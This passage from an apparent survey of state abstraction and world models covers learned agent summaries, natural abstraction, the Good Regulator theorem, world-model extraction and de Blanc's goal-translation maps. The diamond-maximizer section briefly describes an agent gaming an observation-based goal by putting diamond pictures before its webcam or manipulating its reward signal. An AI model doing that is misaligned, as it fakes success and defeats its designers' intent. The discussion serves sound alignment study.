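Chittepu and colleagues also considered requiring the agent to take the same actions with the same probabilities as before, which they show is stricter than requiring the same success rate. For example, two agents can search a kitchen's cupboards in different orders and both find the plate. A summary that changed the search order would fail the stricter test, but it would fail theirs only if the agent succeeded noticeably less often.

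They tested the summaries on 254 new household and science tasks in the text-based environments ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and ran each test three times:

| Agent's input | Average success |
|---|---|
| Learned summary | 81.9% |
| Full history | 80.2% |
| Recent steps only, about as long as the summary | 71.9% |

The difference between the summary and the full history could be due to chance, but the summary's 10-point advantage over recent steps is too large for that, so the summary's content matters as well as its length. The programs cut the input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld. In BabyAI, a navigation game with much longer episodes, they cut it by 95% with no statistically significant change in success.

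The search did not always find a shorter summary. For placing two objects and for experiments with forces, the best program kept the last 40 steps, which saved little or nothing.

Because the summaries consist of named fields, the researchers could hide one kind of information at a time. Hiding the agent's progress through the task lowered success by 36 percentage points, and hiding the places it had searched lowered it by 29. In tasks where the agent had to clean an object and put it away, hiding the record of which objects were clean reduced success from 73% to 4%. The agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. This is state aliasing again, since without the record the agent can't tell whether it has finished cleaning. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference because the agent's instructions already state it, so the summaries could have been smaller.

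When the researchers gave the ALFWorld summaries to a different agent, Qwen-3.5-397B, its overall success was 1.5 points lower than with the full history, a difference that could be due to chance. They still recommend repeating the search for each new model, because a weaker agent may need facts spelled out that a stronger one can infer.

### Untested tasks and goals

A test covers only the states, agents and goals in it, unlike the proof for an exact bisimulation, so it can easily miss a rare but important distinction. Suppose the summary omits something that matters in one episode out of a hundred. This would matter in two or three of the 254 test tasks, and failing all of them would lower success by about one percentage point. Chittepu and colleagues could not have detected a drop that small, because their 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 points worse than the full history to 5.3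 points better.

Li and Shen partly address this by calculating the worst loss in each cell as well as the average. A rare state counts as much as a common one in the worst loss, but only if it is on their list of test states. Adding features can also make the gap disappear simply because every test state ends up with its own combination of features. The best rule is then a lookup table that makes no errors on those states but gives no guidance for any other combination.

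New surroundings can also reveal flaws in a learned summary. Luo and colleagues trained agents with one set of still photographs in the background and tested them with another. All seven methods had trouble, even though the new photographs were as irrelevant to the task as the old ones.

A change of goal is even harder to test for. In ALFWorld, the program for cooling an object and putting it away deletes its list of searched places once the agent has the object. This does no harm in the tests, because the goal never changes during an episode. But if someone asked for a second object, the agent would have no record of where it had already looked.

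## Whether different goals call for the same summary

If most goals needed the same information, an agent could keep one summary and change goals freely. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide variety of agents will learn to describe the world with the same coarse concepts. The LessWrong post *Natural Abstraction* (2023) examines this idea in a very simple game:

1. An encoder φ sees the state x and sends one of k messages.
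2. A policy π sees only the message and picks an action a.
3. The agent gets a utility U(x,a).

The value of an encoder is the expected utility under the best policy for it:

U(φ) = max_π Σ_x p(x) U(x, π(φ(x)))

A deterministic encoder divides the states into k cells, so it is a coarse-graining. Randomness never helps with a single goal, because the encoder can always send the best message for each state. The game is trivial if there are as many messages as states or actions, since the message can then specify exactly which action the policy should take.

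Suppose the state is a whole number from 1 to 6, all equally likely, and the agent has to guess it. The penalty is the squared error, so the best guess for a cell is its average:

| Cells | Best guesses | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (no information) | 3.5 | 2.917 |
| Odd, even | 3, 4 | 2.667 |
| 1–4, 5–6 | 2.5, 5.5 | 0.917 |
| 1–3, 4–6 | 2, 5 | 0.667 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 | 0.25 |

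With two messages, the best cells are 1–3 and 4–6, and learning whether the number is odd or even is almost useless. If the agent instead earns 1 for correctly saying whether the number is odd, the odd and even cells give it a perfect score, while with 1–3 and 4–6 it would be right only two times in three.

Every division of the states into k cells is the best k-message summary for some goal. Suppose the agent earns 1 for naming the cell that contains the state. States in different cells then need different actions, so with only k messages, the encoder must send exactly one message for each cell. By Blackwell's theorem, one noiseless summary is at least as good as another for every goal only if it refines the other. Two different summaries with the same number of cells never refine each other, so if the agent could have any goal, no division into k cells is best for all of them.

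### One more message can change the whole summary

Even for a single goal, the best small summary may not be a coarser version of the best larger one. Suppose the guessing agent starts with the best three cells, 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and is then limited to two messages. If it merges two neighbouring cells, its penalty is 0.917. If it merges 1–2 with 5–6, both remaining cells average 3.5 and the penalty is 2.917, the same as with no information. If it starts again from the six numbers, it can reach 0.667. Coarse-graining in stages can therefore be worse than doing it in one step.

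Splitting one of the best two cells is also worse than starting fresh with three messages. It gives a penalty of at least 0.417, compared with 0.25 for the fresh start.

*Natural Abstraction* gives a more extreme example. The state is a square on a grid with three rows and four columns. The agent earns 4 for naming the right row or 5 for naming the right column, and nothing for a wrong answer. If the encoder can send only three different messages, it should report the row, which guarantees a reward of 4. Reporting the column would work for only three of the four columns, for an average reward of 3.75. With four messages, the encoder should report the column, which guarantees 5. The row and the column have no mutual information, so an agent that goes from three messages to four should discard its old summary entirely.

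Each extra message helps until the agent can take the best action in every state, but the gains don't have to shrink. The post gives an example in which the best expected utility is 0 with one message, 8 with two and 21 with three.

A single bit of information can be useful even in a problem that seems to require more. Suppose a safe has a five-bit password and explodes after a wrong guess. Knowing four of the bits doesn't help, but a yes-or-no message about whether the password is exactly 00000 does, because a yes would let you open the safe.

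### Goals that share a world

So far, a goal could assign any utility to any pair of state and action. In practice, the effects of an action in a given environment don't depend on the agent's goal. *Natural Abstraction* therefore adds a fixed rule that maps each state and action to an outcome, and lets goals differ only in the utility they assign to outcomes. With this restriction, all goals can call for the same summary.

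Suppose a dispenser holds ten prizes, and the state is a square on a grid with four rows and five columns. The agent asks for a prize and names either a row or a column. If it names the correct column, the prize always arrives. If it names the correct row, the prize arrives 99% of the time. If the answer is wrong, no prize arrives.

The same summary is best for every agent that wants a prize, whichever prize it wants, but which summary is best depends on the number of messages. With four messages, the encoder should report the row. Reporting the column would leave one of the five columns without its own message, so the agent would get the prize only 80% of the time. With five messages, the encoder should instead report the column, which is unrelated to the row.

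Agents with different goals can also stop wanting the same summary when more messages are available. Suppose the grid now has four rows and ten columns. Naming the right row still delivers any prize 99% of the time. The agent can also name a single square, which is certain to deliver the prize if the state is that square and its column number matches the prize number. With four messages, all the agents want to know the row. But an agent that wants prize 3 would use a fifth message to pick out a square in column 3, while one that wants prize 7 would pick out a square in column 7.

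According to the post, the agents agree again at 14 messages, but under its stated rules each of the 40 squares needs its own message before every agent is satisfied. The disagreement matters little, because full knowledge of the state raises an agent's chance of getting its prize only from 99% to 99.1%.

These worlds were designed to produce agreement or disagreement, so they don't show which is typical of real environments. The theory of natural latents, variables that capture what several parts of the world have in common, is an attempt to specify when agents should agree. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a later post, makes the weaker claim that learning systems may often arrive at the same concepts under similar pressures, but that a change in their architecture or training could end the agreement. It draws an analogy with sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes from very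 different ancestors.

### What most goals prefer

A summary could be useful for most goals without being the best for all of them. Comparing summaries in pairs by counting the goals each one serves better may not produce a ranking, because the results can be circular. Summary A may be better than B for most goals, B better than C for most, and C better than A for most.

*Natural Abstraction* instead averages over every way of reassigning the utilities to the outcomes. Suppose one summary lets an agent obtain any of prizes 1 to 5 for certain, and another lets it obtain any of prizes 6 to 8 for certain. An agent that wants prize 7 prefers the second summary. But if we assign eight different utilities to the prizes at random, the best prize is among the first five with probability 5/8, so the first summary is better on average.

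Averaged over goals, one summary is at least as good as another if the outcomes attainable with it include a relabelled copy of those attainable with the other. The argument adapts Turner's theorems on power-seeking, in which positions that leave more options open are better for most goals. It assumes that every way of reassigning utilities among outcomes is equally likely, which may not be true of the goals that people or training processes produce.

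### The Good Regulator theorem

Another argument for agreement starts from the range of tasks that one agent has to perform. Its best-known precursor is the Good Regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In their setup, a regulator acts on a system, and the action and the system's state together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcome's entropy is as low as possible.

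*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that a thermostat is the standard example. Suppose the weather changes a room's temperature by −5, 0 or +5 degrees. The thermostat can cancel each change by adding 5, 0 or −5 degrees, respectively, so the temperature stays constant and its entropy is zero.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state. If a regulator chose randomly between two actions with different outcomes in some state, shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator would not be optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and it can drop all but one.

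Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system and conclude that a successful and efficient brain must model its environment. They accept that other regulators can be equally successful without being models, but consider them needlessly complex.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this is a very weak notion of a model. A regulator that copies the state as its output would count, and so would a thermostat that never does anything in a room so well insulated that the weather has no effect. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly.

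A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one. In the discussion under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clean them succeeds only sometimes, while one that does nothing gets the same dirty streets every time, so its outcome has lower entropy. Wentworth replies that one can define an artificial outcome whose entropy falls as expected utility rises, but agrees that the original proof doesn't work for it.

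### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth's version uses expected utility and gives the regulator its information in two rounds. It sees some data X about the system and stores a summary M. Then it sees further data Y, which determines the decision it faces, and acts on M and Y alone. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The regulator always makes the best decision.
- M contains as little information as this allows.
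- Whenever two values of X give different probabilities for the system's states, some value of Y calls for different actions.

M therefore merges two values of X exactly when they give the same probabilities for the system's states. This makes M a sufficient summary, and no coarser summary is sufficient.

Take the operator who gets three readings from the sensor that errs 10% of the time. Suppose the operator has to store a summary of the readings before learning what a fault would cost. Running a sound machine yields 1, so it pays to run the machine whenever the odds of soundness exceed the cost of a fault:

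| "Sound" readings | Odds of soundness | Run if a fault costs 0.05? | If it costs 2? | If it costs 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | Yes | No | No |
| 0 | 1 to 729 | No | No | No |

If the cost were always 2, the majority verdict would still be enough. With three possible costs, each row needs a different plan, so the operator has to store the count.

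Wentworth says that M must store the probabilities themselves, up to a change of encoding. *Natural Abstraction* disputes this, because M only has to store which cell the data fall in. With a sensor that errs 20% of the time, the odds would be 64 to 1, 4 to 1, 1 to 4 and 1 to 64, but the operator would store the same four counts, and even the answers in the table would be the same.

The difference would appear if a fault could cost 6. After two "sound" readings, the operator should run the machine if it has the 10% sensor and stop it if it has the 20% one. To decide correctly whatever a fault costs, the operator therefore needs the right odds, but these can be built into the decision rule instead of the stored summary.

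### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

The more of an agent's decisions we observe, the more precisely we can infer the probabilities behind them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use this to prove that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. Their result goes against a view they trace to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal model because the world is its own best model.

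The assumed environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state exactly and doesn't randomise. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then open it", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate.

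To see how the proof works, suppose a robot pushes a door ten times, and each time the door opens with probability 0.7 and then shuts. The robot meets its goal if it first raises its left arm and the door then opens at most k times, or if it first raises its right arm and the door opens more than k times. It pushes the door the same way in both cases, so its choice of arm shows which result it treats as more likely.

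The best choice is the right arm at k = 6, because the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65, and the left arm at k = 7, because the door opens at most seven times with probability 0.62. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7/10 for the probability that the door opens on a push. This estimate is approximate, since the robot would also switch at 7 if that probability were 0.72, but more pushes give a finer one.

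If the true probability of a transition is P, the theorem limits the error of the estimate to

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, where P is 0.7, this gives:

| Sub-goals the agent can handle, n | Failure rate, δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.205 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.065 |

Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate world model if it can handle very long goals. But an agent that only has to achieve goals with its next action doesn't need one. Its choices can show which of two actions is more likely to work, but not how likely each is to work.

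Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The extracted models still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that their failure rate is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that picked an arm by tossing a fair coin would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. Its failure rate on these goals would therefore be at most 1/2, although nothing could be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also looser for agents that randomise. With 50 pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, the error for the door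 can be up to 0.113, compared with 0.068 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose the robot can bet either that the door will open on every one of the next r pushes or that it will stay shut on the next push. If the door opens with probability 0.7 on each push, an optimal robot bets on it opening every time when r = 3, because 0.7³ = 0.343 is more than 0.3, and on it staying shut when r = 4, because 0.7⁴ = 0.240 is less than 0.3. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of the door opening is between 0.682 and 0.725.

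### What success leaves undetermined

The extracted probabilities are close to the true ones because the theorem assumes that the agent actually succeeds. By contrast, Savage's theory derives an agent's beliefs from its preferences, and those beliefs can be wrong. But Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's choices contain these probabilities. The agent need not plan with them, since a giant table of correct choices would also satisfy the theorem.

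Rare events can be missing from the model. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 can be off by up to 0.0047, almost five times the true value, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to know that the transition is possible.

The theorem also takes the list of states as given. In the earlier problem of waiting or guarding, suppose the agent can achieve every goal about being in A or b. It must then know, at least approximately, how likely each action is to lead from A to b. It need not know how A divides into a1 and a2, because no goal mentions them. A wide range of goals forces an agent to learn a detailed model only if the goals themselves depend on the details. (This is the same effect that left fewer value-equivalent models as Grimm and colleagues added functions.)

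Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds if the agent sees only partial observations, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. It can pursue these goals by moving at random for as long as necessary, and needs its knowledge only for the first choice. The result might not hold if delays were penalized. It fails if the goals refer only to observations, since an agent that always sees the same thing then has nothing to learn.

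*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies goals about observations and requires the agent to do well only on average. In each test, the agent bets on whether some observation will follow a given series of actions. Yes-or-no bets aren't enough to recover the probabilities, because the best bet is the same at 0.6 as at 0.9. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance of winning at which the agent switches to the lottery gives its probability for the event. With ten different lotteries and an average regret of 0.01 (the agent misses 1% of the best possible success rate on average), the root-mean-square error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.15.

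Nayebi also calculates how much an agent loses by forgetting. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, and the agent's memory merges the two histories. If both are equally common, the agent wins 50% of its bets instead of 90%, so its regret, as a fraction of the best achievable win rate, is 0.44. As in the tests of learned summaries, an average can hide this loss if the difference between the histories rarely matters.

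Some questions remain open even if the agent knows every transition probability exactly. Suppose a lamp comes on half the time whether a switch is up or down. In one version, a hidden coin toss controls the lamp and the switch does nothing. In the other, moving the switch up reverses the effect of the coin. If the switch is down and the lamp is on, the lamp would also have been on with the switch up in the first version, but not in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both versions, so the agent can't use them to determine which answer is right.

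Nayebi's last result is that two agents' memories are the same, apart from relabelling, if the agents take the same tests and their average regret approaches zero. It assumes that neither memory separates histories that call for the same confident bets, and that whenever two histories differ in these bets, some test calls for opposite ones. The memories may differ if the agents take different tests. In the six-number game, one agent might have to say only whether the number is odd, and another only whether it is above 3. Both could answer perfectly while dividing the numbers into different cells.

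## Carrying a goal from an old model of the world to a new one

Two agents can divide the same six numbers into different cells, and one agent can divide them differently after it learns something new. If an agent replaces its world model, its goal may still refer to the states of the old one. The standard example is an imaginary AI called the diamond maximizer. *Diamond maximizer*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the task of writing a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms that bond to exactly four other carbon atoms.

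Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In their model, a carbon atom is a basic object with the code 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The goal is defined by the amount of diamond, measured as the number of 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s. The agent then discovers protons and neutrons, and switches to a model in which no basic object has the code 6. Under the old definition, the amount of diamond is now zero whatever the agent does, so all actions score the same. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

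Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two difficulties. If the substrate is unknown, the programmers don't know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They may define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may consist of something else. If the representation is unknown, the programmers know what a diamond is but not how the agent's model represents one. A programmer who knew all of physics would still have this problem if the model were a neural network whose latent state is a long list of numbers.

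The second problem will probably come up before the first. A realistic agent would think about wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, rather than model an aeroplane atom by atom. It could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics.

### Looking for carbon inside a predictive model

AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every program that could compute its observations from its actions. We know what a program's output means because it has to match observations, such as a webcam signal. But the programs only have to predict correctly, so nothing fixes the meaning of their internal memory. One program might simulate atoms, while another might store rules about how stones look without representing atoms.

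One model of the robot's envelopes had a state for "both cards black". Another made the same predictions without that state, so a goal defined in terms of it would refer to nothing there.

The programmers could define the goal in terms of observations instead, since these stay the same when the model changes. But an agent that wants to see diamonds can put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam. De Blanc similarly rejects this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes we want in the world, and the agent may find ways to manipulate it.

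Another option is to let the agent consider only worlds made of classical atoms, so that the goal's definition of carbon always applies. Arbital argues that the agent would still see the results of quantum experiments, and that the simplest explanation left would be an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world around that computer, and it is not clear what it would do in ours. It would behave exactly like an agent that believed in quantum physics but did not care about anything that happens in a quantum world.

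Researchers can sometimes infer an agent's world model from its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem about an agent with a known utility function, which experimenters test by changing variables in its environment or hiding some of its observations. If the agent's regret is at most δ in every such test, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The error bound depends on δ and is zero when δ is zero. But the theorem starts from a list of named variables, so researchers can't use it to find carbon in an unlabelled model. If "carbon" is already on the list, they could use the theorem to learn what the agent believes affects the amount of carbon.

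Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models that programmers can search, for example ones that describe objects and their causes. A program could then look for anything that fits the description of a carbon atom, or for whatever causes the images in a set of labelled photographs of diamonds. If the program found several candidates, the agent could ask the programmers which one they meant. But the agent would first have to find the programmers in its new model, which is the same problem.

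A commenter under the article objects that the difficulty comes only from writing a goal directly into a fixed ontology, which nobody would do with a real system. An agent that learned what a programmer is from its observations could use the same learning process after its model of physics changed. The objection holds for ordinary diamonds, since labelled examples of them would remain valid, but not for cases that nobody could tell apart when they collected the examples.

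### Isotopes

Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, about 1.1% have seven (carbon-13), and a tiny fraction have eight (carbon-14). A goal about carbon written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't specify whether all of these atoms count. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen.

Which carbon isotopes count affects what the agent does. If only carbon-12 counts, an atom in a natural diamond counts only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12. About 95% of atoms (0.989⁵) meet this condition, so the agent would have a reason to use resources to separate isotopes, which would be a waste if every isotope counts.

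*Diamond maximizer* settles the matter by defining carbon as any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. It also measures how long atoms spend in diamond, so a carbon-14 atom counts until it decays. But the programmers could write this definition only because they already knew about neutrons. *Ontology identification problem* leaves the question open and compares it to how much we should care about chimpanzees. People who are used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of them. More facts about brains don't settle how much to care about chimpanzees, because choosing a new definition of "person" already involves deciding what to value.

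### De Blanc's maps between two models

De Blanc proposed a method for automatically translating a goal from an old model to a new one when both have a finite number of hidden states. After each action, a model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. The transition matrix T^x contains the next-state probabilities for action x, and the matrix A contains the observation probabilities. Each column corresponds to one current state and sums to 1. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models have the same actions and observations.

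The method looks for a stochastic map φ from new states to old ones, where φ(o|n) is the probability that new state n corresponds to old state o. The utility of a new state is then the average

U₁(n) = Σ_o φ(o|n) U₀(o).

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from those names, φ should match their states exactly, and if the models are nearly identical, the match should be nearly exact.

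To judge a candidate for φ, the method also needs a map from the old model to the new one. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. The idea, which comes from bisimulation, is that each model should be able to simulate the other. One can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the new state into the old model with φ, applying the old transition matrix, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. The product φ⁻¹T₀^xφ should therefore be close to T₁^x. Likewise, φT₁^xφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀^x.

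Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the remaining error. For a true distribution p and a prediction q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/q_i).

If one outcome is certain, this is just −ln q for that outcome. A prediction that gives the true outcome a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69, and one that gives it a probability of 0 has an infinite penalty. For two matrices, D is the sum over their columns. The best pair of maps minimises

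Σ_x D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The paper prints the observation terms with an extra map in each, as φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. These products do not have the right dimensions, because A already turns states into observations. The version here follows the paper's verbal description.)

### A corridor with five places instead of four

De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor that, according to its model, has four places. It can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. This table shows where each step leads in the two models:

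| From place | Old model, step left | Old model, step right | New model, step left | New model, step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | None | None | 4 | 5 |

Nothing in the corridor is random, so each column of a matrix has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. For example, the second column of T₀^R has its 1 in the third row, because a step right from place 2 leads to place 3. The observation matrices have one row each for seeing the left end, neither end and the right end. The 1s in A₀ are in rows 1, 2, 2 and 3, from the first column to the last. A₁ has one more column with its 1 in row 2.

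De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and makes small changes as long as they improve the score. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

It gave this φ⁻¹ (some columns add up to 0.999 because of rounding):

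| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map φ matches the ends with the ends and divides the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places because of the penalty for impossible outcomes. If φ sent the middle place entirely to old place 2, a step left would lead to old place 1, which φ⁻¹ translates as the new left end. The agent actually arrives in new place 2, so the prediction would give the true outcome a probability of 0. Sending the middle place entirely to old place 3 would cause the same problem for a step right.

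The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so its old utilities are (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying this row by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should still stand at the right end, as we would expect.

Translating from one model to the other and back should ideally return each state to itself. De Blanc says that the products φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to identity matrices. One column of the printed φφ⁻¹ adds up to 1.136, which is impossible for probabilities. Its first entry should be 0.001 instead of 0.137. These are the recomputed probabilities that a round trip ends where it began:

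| Round trip | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old to new to old | 1 | 0.851 | 0.855 | 1 | None |
| New to old to new | 1 | 0.715 | 0.276 | 0.715 | 1 |

Mapping to the old model and back preserves the old places fairly well, but the new middle place maps back to itself with a probability of only 27.6%. It maps to place 2 or place 4 with a probability of about 36% each, because the old model has no state for the middle place.

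The translated predictions of movement are also poor. When the agent steps right from new place 2, the prediction made by way of the old model gives probability 0.715 to landing in place 4 and 0.283 to landing in place 3. In fact the agent always lands in place 3, so the penalty for this column is −ln 0.283 = 1.26. The total penalty for the printed maps is about 6.88, of which 5.30 comes from predicting movement in the new corridor.

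A symmetrical pair of maps does slightly better, with a total of 6.79. In this pair, φ divides the middle place exactly in half, and φ⁻¹ sends each inner old place to the middle with probability 0.29 and to the new place beside the nearer end with probability 0.71. So on this reading of the criterion, de Blanc's best run stopped just short of the best maps.

### When the goal is the second place

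Being at the right end is an easy goal to carry over because the agent can see when it is there and both models use the same observations. Assigning a utility of 1 to seeing the right end would have worked in both models without a map between them.

Suppose the goal were to stand at the second place, with old utilities (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying by φ gives (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the new middle place has a utility of 0.503. The old second place was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, the first description fits place 2 and the second fits the middle place. The old model doesn't determine which description defines the goal.

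Suppose the agent wanted the second place because it had a charger, and charging has a utility of 1. If the charger is at place 2 in the new model, the middle place is worth 0. An agent that can reach only the middle place might then give up a guaranteed utility of 0.4 to go there and get nothing. If the charger is in the middle place instead, an agent that can reach either place goes to place 2 and misses out on the utility of 1.

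Assigning the middle place an averaged utility of 0.503 also discards the agent's uncertainty about where the charger is. That uncertainty would give the agent a reason to look or to ask someone, which it lacks if it treats 0.503 as a fixed utility. Arbital recommends asking the programmers about such ambiguities instead of optimising for a mixture of the possible meanings.

### What the structure leaves out

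The criterion for φ doesn't depend on the utility function, so the method finds the same map whatever the agent wants. An error in the map may therefore be harmless, as it was for the right end, or occur where it does the most harm. If φ maps a new state to the wrong old states with total probability ε, the new state's utility can be off by up to ε times the range of the utilities. For the middle place, ε is about one half. The maximum-likelihood model of the van had a similar weakness.

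Even a perfect score does not guarantee a good translation. Suppose a robot handles a sealed crate that contains either medicine or poison. The two cases look the same and respond the same way to everything the robot can do. If the new model has the same two states under different names, a map that swaps them makes no errors in movement or observation, so it scores zero, the best possible result, just as the correct map does. But the transferred goal would make the robot prefer to deliver poison. De Blanc's requirement that names not matter rules out using the information that would prevent this.

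De Blanc also reports that the search has several local optima, where no small change improves the score although a better pair of maps exists elsewhere. Two runs could therefore give the same agent different goals. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change or when the new model uses time steps of a different length.

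*What's a good ontology?* (2015) takes the paper's main lesson to be that a small change of ontology should change the utility function only slightly, and asks more generally when changing the number of variables in a model leaves its answer unchanged. In the corridor example, adding one place leaves the first goal intact but makes the second ambiguous, so the size of an ontology change doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects a goal.

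### Giving values to new distinctions

Replying to de Blanc, Colthurst (2013) argues that the agent should not have to construct φ from the structure of the models, because the evidence that leads it to a new model usually also shows how the old quantities relate to the new ones. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities. In the crate example, such evidence might be a delivery record that identifies the medicine.

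Colthurst's larger objection is that the transferred utility can be too coarse even when φ is known. Suppose an agent on a line with positions 0 to 9 wants to be as far along as possible, so position x has utility x. It then learns that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. The transferred utility rises in steps, so positions 40 to 49 all get 4 and position 50 gets 5. An agent at 41 that can get no further than 49 has no reason to move. A smooth utility such as x/10 seems closer to what it wanted.

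Colthurst therefore suggests choosing the most plausible new utility function whose average over each group of new states equals the old utility. The agent needs some preferences about utility functions to judge what is plausible, and Colthurst calls these meta-preferences. They might favour functions that are simple, symmetrical, or similar for states that are one action apart. (By this rule x/10 is not quite right, because its average over positions 40 to 49 is 4.45. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere corrects this without affecting any choice.)

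A commenter replies that de Blanc's map is stochastic, so the transferred utilities need not jump. The corridor example supports this. If each old place's utility had been its number, φ would give the new places utilities of 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. These rise more smoothly than a staircase, though the steps around the middle are only about half as large as those at the ends. With a preference for simple functions, one might choose equal steps of 0.75 instead.

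When a state is split into finer ones, requiring their utilities to average to the old utility doesn't determine what each should be. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013, first published in 1993) describes a host who is planning a party and splits the state "rain" into "downpour" and "drizzle". The probabilities of the two may be known, but the host still has to assess new utilities. Suppose an outdoor party in the rain had a utility of 40, and 40% of rain is a downpour. Utilities of 10 for a downpour and 60 for drizzle give the right average, since 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40, but so do 25 and 50. If moving indoors has a utility of 20, the host should move during a downpour in the first case but not in the second.

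The average might also turn out to be wrong. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use a weaker requirement. When an agent splits an act A into two more specific acts, its old utility should equal the average it *expects* to find:

U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the new utilities, q is the probability of the first specific act given A, and E averages over everything the agent might conclude after reflection. The host may therefore decide after reflection that 40 was too high, but should not expect beforehand to do so.

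London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and can either divide it or fight over it. The arborist turns out to want the seeds and the baker the rind. Suppose the arborist values division at 5 and fighting at 6, but suspects that one way of dividing the orange is worth 8 and the other 2. The arborist would fight and get 6 without further thought, but after working out which division is better, can propose the one worth 8. Ignoring the effort of thinking, this gains 2 if the baker agrees. An agent that lets φ fill in the new utilities automatically misses this gain because it never considers which way of dividing the orange is better.

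### Rescuing the utility function

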